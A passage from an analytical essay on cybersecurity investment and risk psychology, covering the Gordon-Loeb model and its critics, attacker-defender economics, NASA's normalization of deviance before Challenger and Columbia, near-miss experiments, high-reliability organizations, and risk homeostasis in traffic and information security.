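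Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, showed that the ceiling does not always hold. Some formulas that satisfy all of Gordon and Loeb's assumptions justify spending up to 50% of the expected loss, and relaxing one technical assumption pushes the limit close to 100%. For example, if a firm expects a threat to cost it $5 million, spending $4.9 million would remove the threat completely, and every dollar spent buys the same reduction, the firm should spend the whole $4.9 million. In practice, defenses sometimes do remove a threat, as modern programming tools do for SQL injection.

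Mathematicians later showed that the 37% rule holds if no dollar removes a larger percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. A defense that eliminates a threat breaks this condition, because the last dollars remove all the remaining risk. But Willemson's more damaging criticism is that there is no reason to think either original formula describes any real system. Without measurements of what security spending achieves, a manager could choose whichever formula supports the budget they already wanted.

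Gordon and Loeb also acknowledged that they did not intend the model for catastrophic losses, because people will reasonably pay more than the expected loss to avoid them. So an AI company could not use the 37% rule to justify modest spending against a failure that might kill large numbers of people.

The model also treats spending as a single decision, whereas attacks often come in bursts, for example after someone discovers a new flaw. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) adds bursts and lets defenses lose value over time. In its simulations, firms that adjusted their spending as attacks arrived did significantly better than firms with a fixed plan. In this model, failed and successful attacks are equally strong signs that more are likely soon, so a firm should respond to either by spending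 more, whereas a defender who felt helpless would spend less.

### What AI could change

AI could change both the chance of a breach and the protection that each dollar buys. Suppose it helps attackers enough to raise a firm's chance of a breach from 80% to 90%. Under the first formula, the best spending on prevention falls from $2.6 million to nothing. A 6% improvement in defensive tools would make some spending worthwhile again. If AI doubles the protection that each dollar buys, the best spending is about $3.0 million, which cuts the chance of a breach to 47%.

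A firm that hears only about the attackers' progress could therefore give up on prevention just as it becomes more worthwhile. But defenders may gain less than it seems if repairs keep lagging behind the discovery of flaws, as they have under Project Glasswing.

Gordon and Loeb's attackers do not react to what the defender does. Ebel and Mitra (2023), in *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions*, replaced them with an attacker who, like the defender, weighs costs against gains, and who can keep trying. In one of their examples, a successful attack is worth $70,000 and each attempt costs $3,500. If each attempt has a 50% chance of working, their formulas imply that the attacker will make about four attempts and succeed 93% of the time. If the defender cuts that chance to 10%, the attacker makes about seven attempts and still succeeds 53% of the time.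 A rational attacker stops attacking only when the chance drops below about 5%, because an attempt then costs more than its expected gain.

A defender partway along this path has made each attempt five times less likely to succeed, but faces more attempts than before and is still more likely than not to be breached. Further spending might drive the attacker away, though the defender could easily conclude that breaches are inevitable. Ebel and Mitra found that the defender's best choice is to spend enough to deter the attacker completely, to spend less than that, or to spend nothing. Complete deterrence can justify spending far more than the 37% rule allows, sometimes close to the whole potential loss.

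If AI cut the cost of an attempt from $3,500 to $350, the defender would have to push the attacker's chance of success below 0.5% to make the attacker leave. Cheaper attacks shrink the range of situations in which complete deterrence is sure to be the best choice, and cheaper defense widens it. If both became cheaper by the same proportion, the range would not change. This reasoning does not apply to a government spy who does not need to make a profit.

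AI might also weaken the part of "assume breach" that relies on people noticing an intruder in time. Bianco, in *Why Assume AI Breach is the Next Evolution in Security*, argues that detection and response will fail if they depend on human analysts while an attack takes minutes. According to Mandiant, the typical time between one criminal group breaking in and a second gaining access had already fallen from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Limits on what each account can open do not depend on reaction time, so they should hold up better than a plan that relies on people to spot and remove intruders. Still, Mandiant did not regard 2025 as the year when AI directly caused breaches, and attributed the vast majority of that year's successful intrusions to ordinary human and organizational failures.

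### Whether accepting breaches excuses neglect

Some advocates of "assume breach", such as Fier, are open to the accusation that they have given up on prevention. The Atlanta Fed's *Should We Throw in the Towel* asks whether companies should abandon prevention in favor of response, and concludes that they should pursue both. A Mandiant report calls prevention "ideal" and preparation "mandatory", but also urges companies to repair flaws quickly. Kutscher estimates that attackers now exploit flaws an average of seven days before a fix comes out, so repairs cannot stop every attack, but they do stop attackers who try to use the same flaws later.

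Zero trust is also a form of prevention, and Rose and colleagues include preventing data breaches among its aims. The hospital in the earlier example accepted that someone might get into its network and prevented that person from reaching the records. Its managers would have misunderstood zero trust if they had bought monitoring software and let every employee's login open everything.

Better preparation can, however, make it sensible for a firm to spend less on prevention and accept more breaches. Suppose good backups cut the possible loss from $10 million to $5 million for the earlier firm with a 50% chance of a breach. Under the first formula, its best spending on prevention falls from $1.8 million to $0.8 million, and the remaining chance of a breach rises from 14% to 29%. Its total expected cost still falls by $1 million, not counting the cost of the backups.

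But the firm would make the same cut even if half the loss fell on its customers. APNIC's *Three security invariants could prevent 65% of breaches* (2025), an essay by a security engineer who worked at Google and Stripe, argues that customers usually do bear part of the loss. Breaches are so common, the author writes, that companies have very little incentive to prevent them. The people whose data attackers steal bear much of the cost through fraud and identity theft, while the company may pay a dollar or two per person each year for credit monitoring. Security chiefs cannot promise that more spending will prevent every incident, so chief executives do the minimum and deal with breaches as they come.

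Fines could make companies bear more of the cost of breaches, but they have often been smaller than first announced. The UK's data protection regulator proposed fining British Airways £183 million and the hotel company Marriott £99 million, then reduced the fines to £20 million and £18.4 million, citing reasons that included the pandemic and the companies' cooperation. Rules requiring companies to disclose breaches may do little to prevent them if companies respond mainly by hiring lawyers.

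The essay also offers evidence that much of the harm is avoidable. Its author used AI models to analyze about 70 breaches from public sources and concluded that three controls could have prevented over 65% of them. The controls are requiring employees to touch a physical security key to log in, letting company systems contact only approved internet addresses, and letting those systems run only approved software. The 65% figure is probably too high. The public accounts often lacked detail, and an attacker blocked by one of these controls might have found another way in. The author similarly notes that locking nine of a house's ten doors does not stop a burglar who tries the tenth.

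Even if the true figure were half as large, many companies would be leaving out protections that work. They could do so without being fatalistic. Under the first formula, a firm with an 80% chance of a breach that would cause a $10 million loss should spend $2.6 million on security if it bears the whole loss, but nothing if its customers bear half. Making the firm pay for its customers' losses would change that result, while convincing its executives that breaches are preventable would not.

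## The view that standards slip because failures are survived

A company may decide to skip a protection because its customers will bear the losses, but defenders can end up just as exposed without deciding to take the risk. They break one of their own safety rules, nothing bad happens, and breaking it seems a little more acceptable the next time. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. She developed the idea in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of why NASA kept launching space shuttles after it had found damage to a critical seal.

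### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. A joint in one of its two booster rockets had failed. The contractor Morton Thiokol built each booster from steel segments and sealed each joint with two rubber O-rings, the second as a backup for the first. Putty was supposed to keep the heat away from both.

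According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither Thiokol nor NASA expected hot gas to touch the O-rings that sealed the booster joints. But in a 1977 test, pressure slightly opened a joint that the designers had expected it to close. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, the NASA center that managed the boosters, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". Thiokol doubted that the opening would cause significant problems, and the shuttle began flying with that design.

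| Flight | What engineers found afterward | What NASA and Thiokol did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eroded a ring to a depth of 0.053 inches | Left it out of the top-level review before the next flight |
| February 1984 | Rings in two joints had eroded | Flew again, "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion" |
| January 1985 | Gas had passed the first ring in both boosters, after the coldest launch so far | Judged the condition "not desirable but is acceptable" |
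| April 1985 | One ring had eroded by 0.171 inches and never sealed, and its backup had eroded too | Imposed a launch constraint, then waived it before each flight |

In 1984, Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could erode an O-ring by at most 0.090 inches. In a laboratory test, a ring had still sealed with 0.095 inches missing, a margin of about 5%, so NASA concluded that erosion was no reason to stop flying. NASA had originally expected no erosion, so any erosion was a warning. After the decision, a ring with 0.05 inches missing seemed to confirm the calculation.

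The ring that lost 0.171 inches in April 1985 should have ended confidence in that calculation. Engineers instead blamed the leak test that crews ran before launch. They decided that the putty could hide a ring that was not sealing when the test pressure was low, so they raised the pressure. But the higher-pressure air blew holes in the putty, and hot gas came through them. The share of flights with damage to the rings in the boosters' nozzle joints had already risen from 12% to 56% when NASA first raised the test pressure there, and it reached 88% after the second increase. Thiokol and NASA knew that the higher pressure was connected to the damage and accepted this because they wanted to be sure that the rings sealed.

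In December 1982, Marshall accepted that the backup ring might not work once the joint opened, and reclassified the joint as having no dependable backup. Shuttle rules required a backup, so NASA waived the requirement in March 1983, about a week before a launch. But managers kept citing the backup ring as a reason it was safe to fly.

Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, imposed the launch constraint in July 1985 and then waived it six times in a row. When the commission asked what a constraint meant, he said NASA had to check whether the latest damage was "within our experience base", which grew with each damaged flight. The constraint covered only the nozzle joint, although the joints between the booster's segments had been eroding too. The failure of one of those segment joints destroyed Challenger.

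### The night before the launch

Forecasters expected about 26°F at launch time. Thiokol's engineers worried that the cold would make the rubber too stiff to follow the metal as the joint opened. In their tests, a ring at 100°F stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. On a conference call that evening, they recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F, the temperature on the coldest earlier flight.

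The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed the argument that followed. Marshall's managers asked Thiokol's Roger Boisjoly to quantify the danger, and he could not. Someone pointed out that soot had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer and took about thirty. During the break, a senior vice president told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then recommended launching.

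Lund later testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." Until then, Thiokol had always had to prove that it *was* ready. NASA's earlier decisions to accept the erosion help explain the reversal. Anyone who wanted to stop had to supply new proof, but nobody had prioritized the tests that might have produced it, because the erosion was considered acceptable.

Better evidence was already in the flight records. The managers looked only at the temperatures of the flights with damage and saw no pattern. Across all the flights, rings were damaged on all four at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage only about once in 300 times.

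### Vaughan's three causes

Vaughan had expected to find misconduct. She told Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that, from the commission's report, it looked like "amoral, calculating managers who threw caution to the wind". That description matches a standard theory of corporate crime. Vaughan's *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* calls it the "amoral calculator" model, in which a firm breaks the rules when it expects to gain more than it will lose in penalties.

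Vaughan drew on 160 interviews from the commission's investigation and 122,000 pages of NASA material, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. She found managers who had followed NASA's procedures and believed the shuttle was safe. In *System Effects*, she names three causes that together could produce a disaster even if no one meant to take a reckless risk.

One was the culture of the group that worked on the seals. Its members came to believe that the damage was harmless, partly because of the order in which they saw the evidence. A flight without damage often followed one with damage, which suggested that the latest fix had worked. The cold of January 1985 was so unusual for Florida that it seemed unlikely to return. Eventually damage became so common that it seemed normal for the joint.

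Pressure to produce made that belief convenient, because NASA had to keep to its schedule partly to secure its yearly funding from Congress. It still grounded the shuttle for problems that plainly threatened the vehicle, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine, which suggests its managers cared about safety. But it kept flying when a problem was ambiguous and the shuttle seemed to be tolerating it.

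Vaughan called the remaining cause structural secrecy, meaning that the way an organization is arranged can hide a danger even when nobody is concealing it. Senior officials depended on the booster team for their information, and each level of review shortened it. After the cold flight of January 1985, an 18-page analysis that discussed temperature was reduced to a one-page chart that left temperature out. At about 11:30 p.m. on the night before the launch, Mulloy told the shuttle program's manager that rough seas might keep ships from recovering the boosters. He did not mention the two-hour argument about the seals, which he considered settled. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident noted that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to that argument.

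Not everyone involved acted in equally good faith. In July 1985, Boisjoly warned his managers of "a catastrophe of the highest order" if a joint between segments failed as the nozzle joint had. His colleague Robert Ebeling opened an October report with the word "HELP!" In December, Thiokol asked NASA to mark the erosion problem as closed while its own engineers were still looking for a solution. When asked why he had written the request, Thiokol's Brian Russell answered, "Because I was asked to do it." According to *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, the commission concluded that managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous.

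Vaughan's theory explains very well how erosion came to seem ordinary by 1984. It explains 1985 less well, because by then several of the people who knew the seals best no longer considered erosion ordinary. From that point, the explanation has to rest mostly on schedule pressure and the chain of command.

### The same mistake with foam

In February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth, killing another crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank had hit its left wing 82 seconds after launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that NASA had treated foam much as it had treated the O-rings. The design allowed for no foam strikes, but shuttles repeatedly lost foam and still returned safely. The report compared engineers' past experience to an "elastic waistband" that stretched to fit each larger departure from the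 design. NASA came to think of foam damage as something to repair between flights.

In October 2002 a large piece of foam struck a booster. Managers set a deadline for dealing with the problem, then postponed it until after Columbia's flight. Once Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing. Managers told them to show a "mandatory need" for the pictures, which was hard to do without seeing the wing.

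This is weaker support for Vaughan than it first appears, because *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* points out that she largely wrote the chapter that draws the comparison. The board's report therefore applies her theory again rather than testing it independently. Foam is still a clearer example than Challenger in one respect. The board looked for a trail of increasingly alarmed memos like the ones before Challenger and found none, so the belief that foam was harmless seems to have been sincere and widely shared.

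Columbia also suggests that one disaster may not teach an organization to keep its standards. After Challenger, NASA changed its procedures, replaced managers and set up a new safety office, and the extent of these changes even became a reason to feel safe. But Vaughan notes that the office never got the direct authority the commission had asked for, and later budget cuts undid other improvements.

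### Why a run of successes proves so little

Challenger's last launch was the 25th of the shuttle program, and all 24 earlier crews had come home. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that people at NASA disagreed enormously about what that record meant. Working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

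As with breaches over several years, the chance of *n* safe flights in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is now the chance of disaster on each flight.

| Safe flights in a row | Chance if 1 flight in 100 fails | Chance if 1 in 100,000 fails |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 79% | nearly 100% |
| 87 | 42% | 99.9% |
| 230 | 10% | 99.8% |

The managers' and engineers' estimates differ by a factor of 1,000, yet 24 safe flights were only about 1.3 times as likely if the managers were right than if the engineers were. Someone who initially found the two estimates equally plausible should have ended up 56% confident in the managers' figure. It would take about 230 safe flights to favor the managers by ten to one. NASA flew 87 missions without a major accident between Challenger and Columbia, and even that record had a 42% chance if the engineers were right.

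A single failed flight, by contrast, is very informative, because it is 1,000 times as likely under the engineers' estimate as under the managers'. An organization that waits for a failure before reassessing the risk will learn almost nothing about it until a flight is lost.

The shuttle's record contained better information than the count of safe returns, which treated a flight with a burned seal the same as one with a perfect seal. Feynman objected in particular to the claim that the seals had "a safety factor of three" because erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a seal failed in a test. He wrote that if a crack runs a third of the way through a beam in a new bridge, the bridge has no safety factor, since the design allowed for no cracks.

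The same calculation applies to security teams. Suppose a company lets administrators log in with only a password, against its own policy, and three years pass without a breach. If the shortcut carries a 10% chance of a breach each year, the company had a 73% chance of avoiding one for three years. If the yearly chance is 1%, it had a 97% chance. Three years without a breach are therefore little evidence of which rate is right. Records of how often attackers tried stolen passwords on those accounts, and how far they got, would be much better evidence.

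### Experiments on near misses

Experiments can come closer to showing that surviving problems leads people to tolerate them, because researchers decide who hears about a lucky escape. A disaster that follows years of tolerated problems cannot establish that cause.

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked people, including NASA employees, to judge a fictional manager of an unmanned space mission. Under time pressure, the manager had skipped an outside review and left a possible design flaw uninvestigated. In one version of the story, the mission went smoothly. In another, the flaw caused a problem, but the spacecraft survived because the sun happened to be in the right position. In the third, the spacecraft was lost. The manager's decisions were the same in all three. People rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the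 smooth mission, but lower after the loss.

Dillon and Tinsley also had people operate a simulated Mars rover and decide whether to keep driving when a storm might damage it. Those who had learned of earlier near misses were more willing to drive on, even though everyone was given the same odds of damage and the near misses added no information about the danger. The researchers concluded that the same stated probability felt less threatening to people who knew of the near misses.

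A near miss can make people more or less careful, depending on how they interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied decisions about hurricanes, Caribbean cruises and deepwater oil drilling. People who saw a past escape as a disaster that did not happen treated it as a sign of resilience and took fewer precautions afterward. When details of the escape made it look like a disaster that *almost* happened, people treated it as a sign of vulnerability and protected themselves more.

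Suppose an intruder steals an administrator's password and launches ransomware, but a bug stops it from locking any files. The security team could report that the company suffered no damage. It could also report that a criminal controlled every server for nine days and that only the criminal's mistake saved the company. Both reports would be accurate, but the experiments suggest that the second is much more likely to get the password problem fixed.

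*Heuristics and Biases in Cyber Security Dilemmas*, by Rosoff, Cui and John (2013), comes closest to cybersecurity. In the first experiment, the researchers varied whether people were asked to imagine a past near miss and whether the choices described possible gains or possible losses. Imagining a near miss made people choose *safer* options when the choices described gains. In the second experiment, every choice described losses, and people imagined a false alarm, a near miss or an attack that had destroyed data. Those who imagined the attack were the most cautious, followed by the near-miss group and then the false-alarm group.

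These results fit the idea that people become more cautious after a near miss when they recognize it as one, but not a simple rule that surviving makes people careless. The result for false alarms may matter more to security teams, which deal with far more false alarms than near misses. But all three studies used imagined or simulated situations and measured a few decisions at most. Normalization of deviance is supposed to happen in groups over years, and none of these experiments measured whether a group's written standard loosened.

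### Telling normalization from other lapses

After a disaster, every problem that was tolerated beforehand looks like an obvious warning. Feynman said that continuing to fly the shuttle was like playing Russian roulette, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board objected that someone playing Russian roulette knows death may be imminent, whereas NASA's managers did not know this. Every shuttle that returned had many things wrong with it, and most of those problems never hurt anyone. Investigators study the organizations that had disasters, so they rarely see how many others tolerated similar problems and were right to. Without that comparison, we cannot say how dangerous it usually is to normalize such problems.

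The other common problem is that people now use the term for almost any bad habit. PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary on a US government patient safety website, applies it to a culture that minimizes, explains away or dismisses unwelcome test results. That could describe one careless doctor as well as a hospital whose standards have slowly slipped. Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules* quotes a stricter definition from Vaughan, in which conduct that outsiders would see as deviant becomes normal to the people inside.

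The idea would stay testable if it were applied only to cases where an organization stated a standard in advance, its members repeatedly departed from it, and they accepted the departures in good faith because nothing bad had followed. The O-ring case meets all three conditions, at least until 1985. The design allowed no erosion, but erosion kept happening, and managers recorded their reasons for accepting it in formal reviews that others could read.

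Many security failures are not cases of standards slipping in this way. A company that never set a deadline for repairing flaws has no standard to depart from. An engineer who skips one update before a holiday has departed from the standard only once. An executive who hides overdue repairs from an auditor knows the delays are unacceptable, so this is misconduct. An organization may also relax a rule because it has learned something. For years, many companies made staff change their passwords every few months. NIST advised against this in 2017 because people responded by choosing weaker passwords. Dropping the rule was an improvement, even though an auditor with an old checklist would have recorded a departure.

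A clearer case would be a security team that promises to repair critical flaws within 14 days, then grants a 30-day exception for one troublesome system. No one breaches the system, and a year later the team has forty exceptions, some renewed five times, and no longer has to explain a 60-day repair. The same would apply to an AI company that kept releasing products that had exceeded one of its own safety limits.

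Many companies keep lists of such exceptions, so researchers could test the theory. If surviving failures loosens standards, a team can be expected to renew more exceptions after harmless incidents than after similar incidents that caused damage. If exceptions grow with the team's workload regardless of whether incidents cause damage, the team is probably understaffed. That would still be dangerous, but hiring people would help more than warnings about complacency.

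### Organizations that expect failure and stay alert

Some organizations seem to survive for decades without becoming careless. Starting in the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power plants, where small mistakes can kill many people but seldom do, and called them high-reliability organizations. Weick and Sutcliffe, in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001), listed "preoccupation with failure" first among the habits of these organizations, meaning that staff treat small errors as signs of larger trouble. In an emergency, the person who knows most takes charge, whatever their rank.

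In an often-told story from the carrier *Carl Vinson*, a sailor reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could suck it in. Commanders sent the aircraft already in the air to land elsewhere until the crew found the tool. The next day they held a ceremony to commend the sailor, whose mistake had caused the disruption. At Thiokol, by contrast, Boisjoly and Ebeling complained that the company was holding up their work on the seals.

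This research is encouraging for anyone worried about the phrase "when, not if". Carrier crews always expect things to go wrong, which seems to make them more careful. But they also practice constantly and see the results of their work within minutes. A security team that hears every day that breaches are inevitable, but never rehearses for one, shares the crews' expectation of failure without the practice that goes with it.

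Critics doubt that alertness is so effective. Charles Perrow, in *Normal Accidents* (1984), argued that in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another, failures will sometimes combine in ways nobody could foresee, however careful the staff. Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) found a series of close calls in the US nuclear weapons system, despite its excellent safety record. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing a fence for a saboteur and raised the alarm. At an air base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them on the runway. Sagan found that the military had often learned little from such incidents, partly because the people involved had reasons to play them down.

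Researchers also picked these organizations for their good records, but the shuttle figures show that a good record can prove little. Before Challenger's last launch, the shuttle had flown 24 missions without losing a crew. NASA had layers of formal review, a famous engineering tradition and staff who took pride in safety. A researcher looking for high-reliability organizations then might well have chosen NASA. The habits that Weick and Sutcliffe describe may still prevent accidents, but to show this, researchers would need to compare organizations that have those habits with similar ones that do not, including some that failed.

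### Why this is not fatalism

Standards at NASA could slip without anyone believing that disaster was inevitable. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board described a "culture of invincibility" before both the Challenger and Columbia accidents, which is nearly the opposite belief. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident wrote that managers came to accept O-ring erosion as "unavoidable", but the managers kept flying because they were confident that this damage would not lead to a disaster.

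A fatalistic security team and a complacent one may both leave a server unrepaired for six months. The fatalistic team thinks attackers will get in whatever it does, so it needs evidence that repairs work. The complacent team thinks the server is fine because nobody has broken into it yet, so it needs evidence that the danger is real. Warning that a breach is only a matter of time could discourage the fatalistic team but prompt the complacent one to act.

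## The view that people adjust until risk feels acceptable

If people try to keep their risk at a level they can accept, they should become more careful when they hear that a danger is growing. The psychologist Gerald Wilde (1982), in *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis*, went further, arguing that a population's accident rate ultimately depends only on the amount of risk its members are willing to take. If he was right, better brakes and wider roads make no lasting difference to the accident rate, because drivers offset the extra safety by going faster or paying less attention.

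### A thermostat for risk

In Wilde's theory, every driver has a target level of risk, which depends on what the driver expects to gain and lose by taking chances. Someone late for a job interview will probably accept more risk than someone out for a Sunday drive. Drivers speed up or relax when the road feels safer than their target, and slow down when it feels more dangerous. Together, their choices produce the accident rate, which then affects how dangerous the road feels.

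Wilde compares this loop to a thermostat in the ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011). Opening a window cools the room until the heating brings the temperature back up, and only a new setting changes it for good. He therefore expects little from safer equipment and more from changing how much risk people want to take, for example by rewarding workers who avoid accidents. He allows one exception, which is that people who consistently underestimate a danger can stay above their target level of risk indefinitely, just as a thermometer that is consistently wrong keeps a room away from its set temperature.

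Risk compensation is the weaker claim that people give back *some* of the safety they gain. Suppose a device cuts the risk per mile by 40%, and people respond by driving 15% more. Their total risk falls by 31%, to 0.60 × 1.15 = 0.69 of what it was. Homeostasis predicts no fall. To cancel the benefit through mileage alone, people would have to drive 67% more.

The traffic researcher Leonard Evans wrote a formula that covers both claims, in Science Serving Society's *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991):

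actual improvement = (1 + *f*) × expected improvement

The expected improvement is what engineers would predict if nobody changed their behavior. If *f* is 0, nobody reacts. If it is −1, people's reactions cancel the whole benefit, and below −1 the measure backfires. In the example above, *f* is −0.225. If homeostasis holds, *f* must settle at −1 for every measure that doesn't change people's target level of risk.

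### The evidence from roads

In the 1960s the US government made car manufacturers install seat belts, padded instrument panels and other safety features (Econlib, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). The economist Sam Peltzman concluded in 1975 that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023). He thought the rules had saved people inside cars, but that drivers had become more reckless and killed more people outside them.

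Other researchers soon challenged this result. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) argued that Peltzman's analysis did not justify his conclusions. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found that drivers took some extra risks, but the engineering benefits far outweighed them. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) ran Peltzman's model on richer data and found little or no sign of extra risk-taking. All of this work relied on accident statistics, which cannot easily show whether the drivers who got safer cars were the ones taking more risks.

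A study of Munich taxis came closer to showing this. Anti-lock brakes stop the wheels from locking when the driver brakes hard, which makes the car easier to control on slippery roads. One German researcher had predicted that fitting them to every car would prevent 10% to 15% of severe crashes. Researchers then randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with or without them. Random assignment matters because drivers who take more risks may be more likely to buy anti-lock brakes.

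The taxis with anti-lock brakes had as many crashes overall as the others. Some kinds of crash became less common and others more common, and the drivers seemed to become less careful on snow and ice. Wilde cited the taxis in support of his theory, but according to the chapter for Science Serving Society, the additional crashes were less severe than the ones the brakes prevented. The brakes therefore seem to have reduced harm, though by less than engineers expected, which fits risk compensation better than homeostasis.

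A Finnish experiment is better evidence for Wilde. Researchers put reflector posts along 548 kilometers of randomly chosen highway and left another 586 kilometers without them. According to Wilde's account in the ILO Encyclopaedia, drivers went faster at night where there were posts, and there was no sign that the accident rate fell.

Sweden's switch from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967 was a test of what happens when people expect *more* danger. Many people feared a wave of crashes, but deaths fell substantially, as they did when Iceland switched. Wilde's explanation was that drivers had overestimated the danger. As they learned that the roads were safer than they had feared, they relaxed, and serious accidents returned to their earlier trend.

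The Swedish case is probably the best illustration of Wilde's loop. It is weaker as proof, because people tend to concentrate on any unfamiliar task and relax once they are used to it, whether or not they have a target level of risk. Still, Swedish drivers became more careful when they expected more danger, which is the opposite of what critics of "when, not if" fear. The drivers also had an obvious way to protect themselves, which was to slow down.

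### What the critics rejected

Evans (1986), in *Risk Homeostasis Theory and Traffic Accident Data*, compared the theory with a wide variety of accident data and found that none of the data fitted it. He accepted that drivers could cancel the whole benefit of a safety measure, but found that this was not particularly common. His later chapter gives examples of almost the full range of responses.

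| Change | What happened | Value of *f* |
|---|---|---|
| Laws requiring seat belts | Deaths fell about as much as engineers expected | Close to 0 |
| Cars with faster acceleration | Drivers pulled out in front of closer traffic, using up about three quarters of the extra safety margin | Between −1 and 0 |
| New traffic signals | The kinds of crash changed, but not the total number | −1 |
| Painted pedestrian crosswalks | Cars hit about twice as many people, relative to the number crossing | Below −1 |

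Wilde replied the same year in *Notes on the Interpretation of Traffic Accident Data and of Risk Homeostasis Theory* (1986), arguing that Evans had misread some of the data and that other parts were consistent with the theory. Wilde also cited research that found no fall in deaths from seat belt laws, whereas Evans thought the evidence ruled out "beyond doubt" that drivers had canceled the benefit of belts.

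*Risk Homeostasis in Information Security* (Renaud and Warkentin, 2017) reports that Brian O'Neill and Allan Williams compared the theory to the belief that the earth is flat. More usefully, O'Neill and Williams also argued that people may well react to a change in risk, but not always in the same way or to the same extent. According to *Do Safety Measures Really Work?* (McKenna, 1985), the theory has to assume that people have a simple sense of their accident risk, notice every change in it, can fully compensate for each change, and cannot be stopped from doing so. Few drivers know whether their doors contain steel beams that protect them in a side collision, so the beams can hardly make most of them drive faster.

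In *Risky Business* (2000), James Hedlund reviewed the dispute and was more sympathetic to the idea that people compensate. He warned safety workers never to assume that behavior will stay the same. But he expected compensation mainly when people notice a safety measure, are personally affected by it, have something to gain from taking more risk, and are free to do so.

The theory is also hard to refute because nobody can directly observe people's target level of risk. Wilde argued that traffic accidents per head of population had shown no downward trend over the twentieth century, after allowing for periods of high unemployment, when he thought people's targets fell. If any lasting fall in accidents can count as evidence of a lower target, nobody can disprove the theory with accident statistics alone.

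The evidence indicates that risk compensation often happens but usually cancels only part of a safety measure's benefit. It does not support a general rule that people return to a fixed level of risk.

### Do people with better security take more risks?

Pattinson and Anderson suggested in 2004 that risk homeostasis might affect information security. For example, an employee who knows the company scans every email might click on links more freely, or someone with antivirus software might stop making backups. Jardine (2020) tested a revised version of the theory in *The Case against Commercial Antivirus Software* and argued that new security technology can make people less secure.

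Renaud and Warkentin explain why this view is hard to confirm in cybersecurity. Researchers cannot ethically expose people to real attacks to see how they react. Participants in a simulated attack have nothing to lose, so they may take risks just to win. Unlike drivers, who experience the road every day, most people have little idea how likely a cyberattack is, so they cannot match their behavior to the danger. And since employers tell staff which behavior is right, an employee who seems cautious may only be trying to stay out of trouble.

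They suggest comparing two similar organizations, one of which uses an email service that catches more fraudulent messages and has told its staff so. Finding two organizations that are similar enough is hard. The researchers should also count clicks per fraudulent message that gets through, because a better filter would reduce the number of successful attacks even if the staff became careless.

Hedlund's conditions suggest that ordinary users may not compensate much. Renaud and Warkentin note that antivirus software mostly works out of sight, and company rules often leave employees little choice. Defenders, by contrast, know which protections they have installed, are usually short of time, and often decide which repairs can wait. A security team that has just bought a good ransomware detector is therefore more likely to compensate than the employees it protects.

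Even if a team gave back all the safety it gained, this would not prove it had a target level of risk. One example is the firm that could sensibly spend less on prevention once it had good backups. The backups halve the cost of a breach, but under Gordon and Loeb's formula *S* = *v*^(*az* + 1), the firm's best response doubles the chance of one, so its expected loss from breaches stays at about $1.44 million.

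The firm has only compared costs with benefits, even though the result looks like perfect homeostasis. If its tools instead became twice as effective per dollar, the same calculation would halve its expected loss. A theory based on a fixed target would not predict that the result depends on what improved.

### When safer AI could mean more risk

Competition can make compensation much stronger. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, a study of Formula One racing, estimates that changes in safety between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. Racing drivers have more reason than commuters to use a safer car to go faster, because the extra speed may win them the race rather than just save a few minutes.

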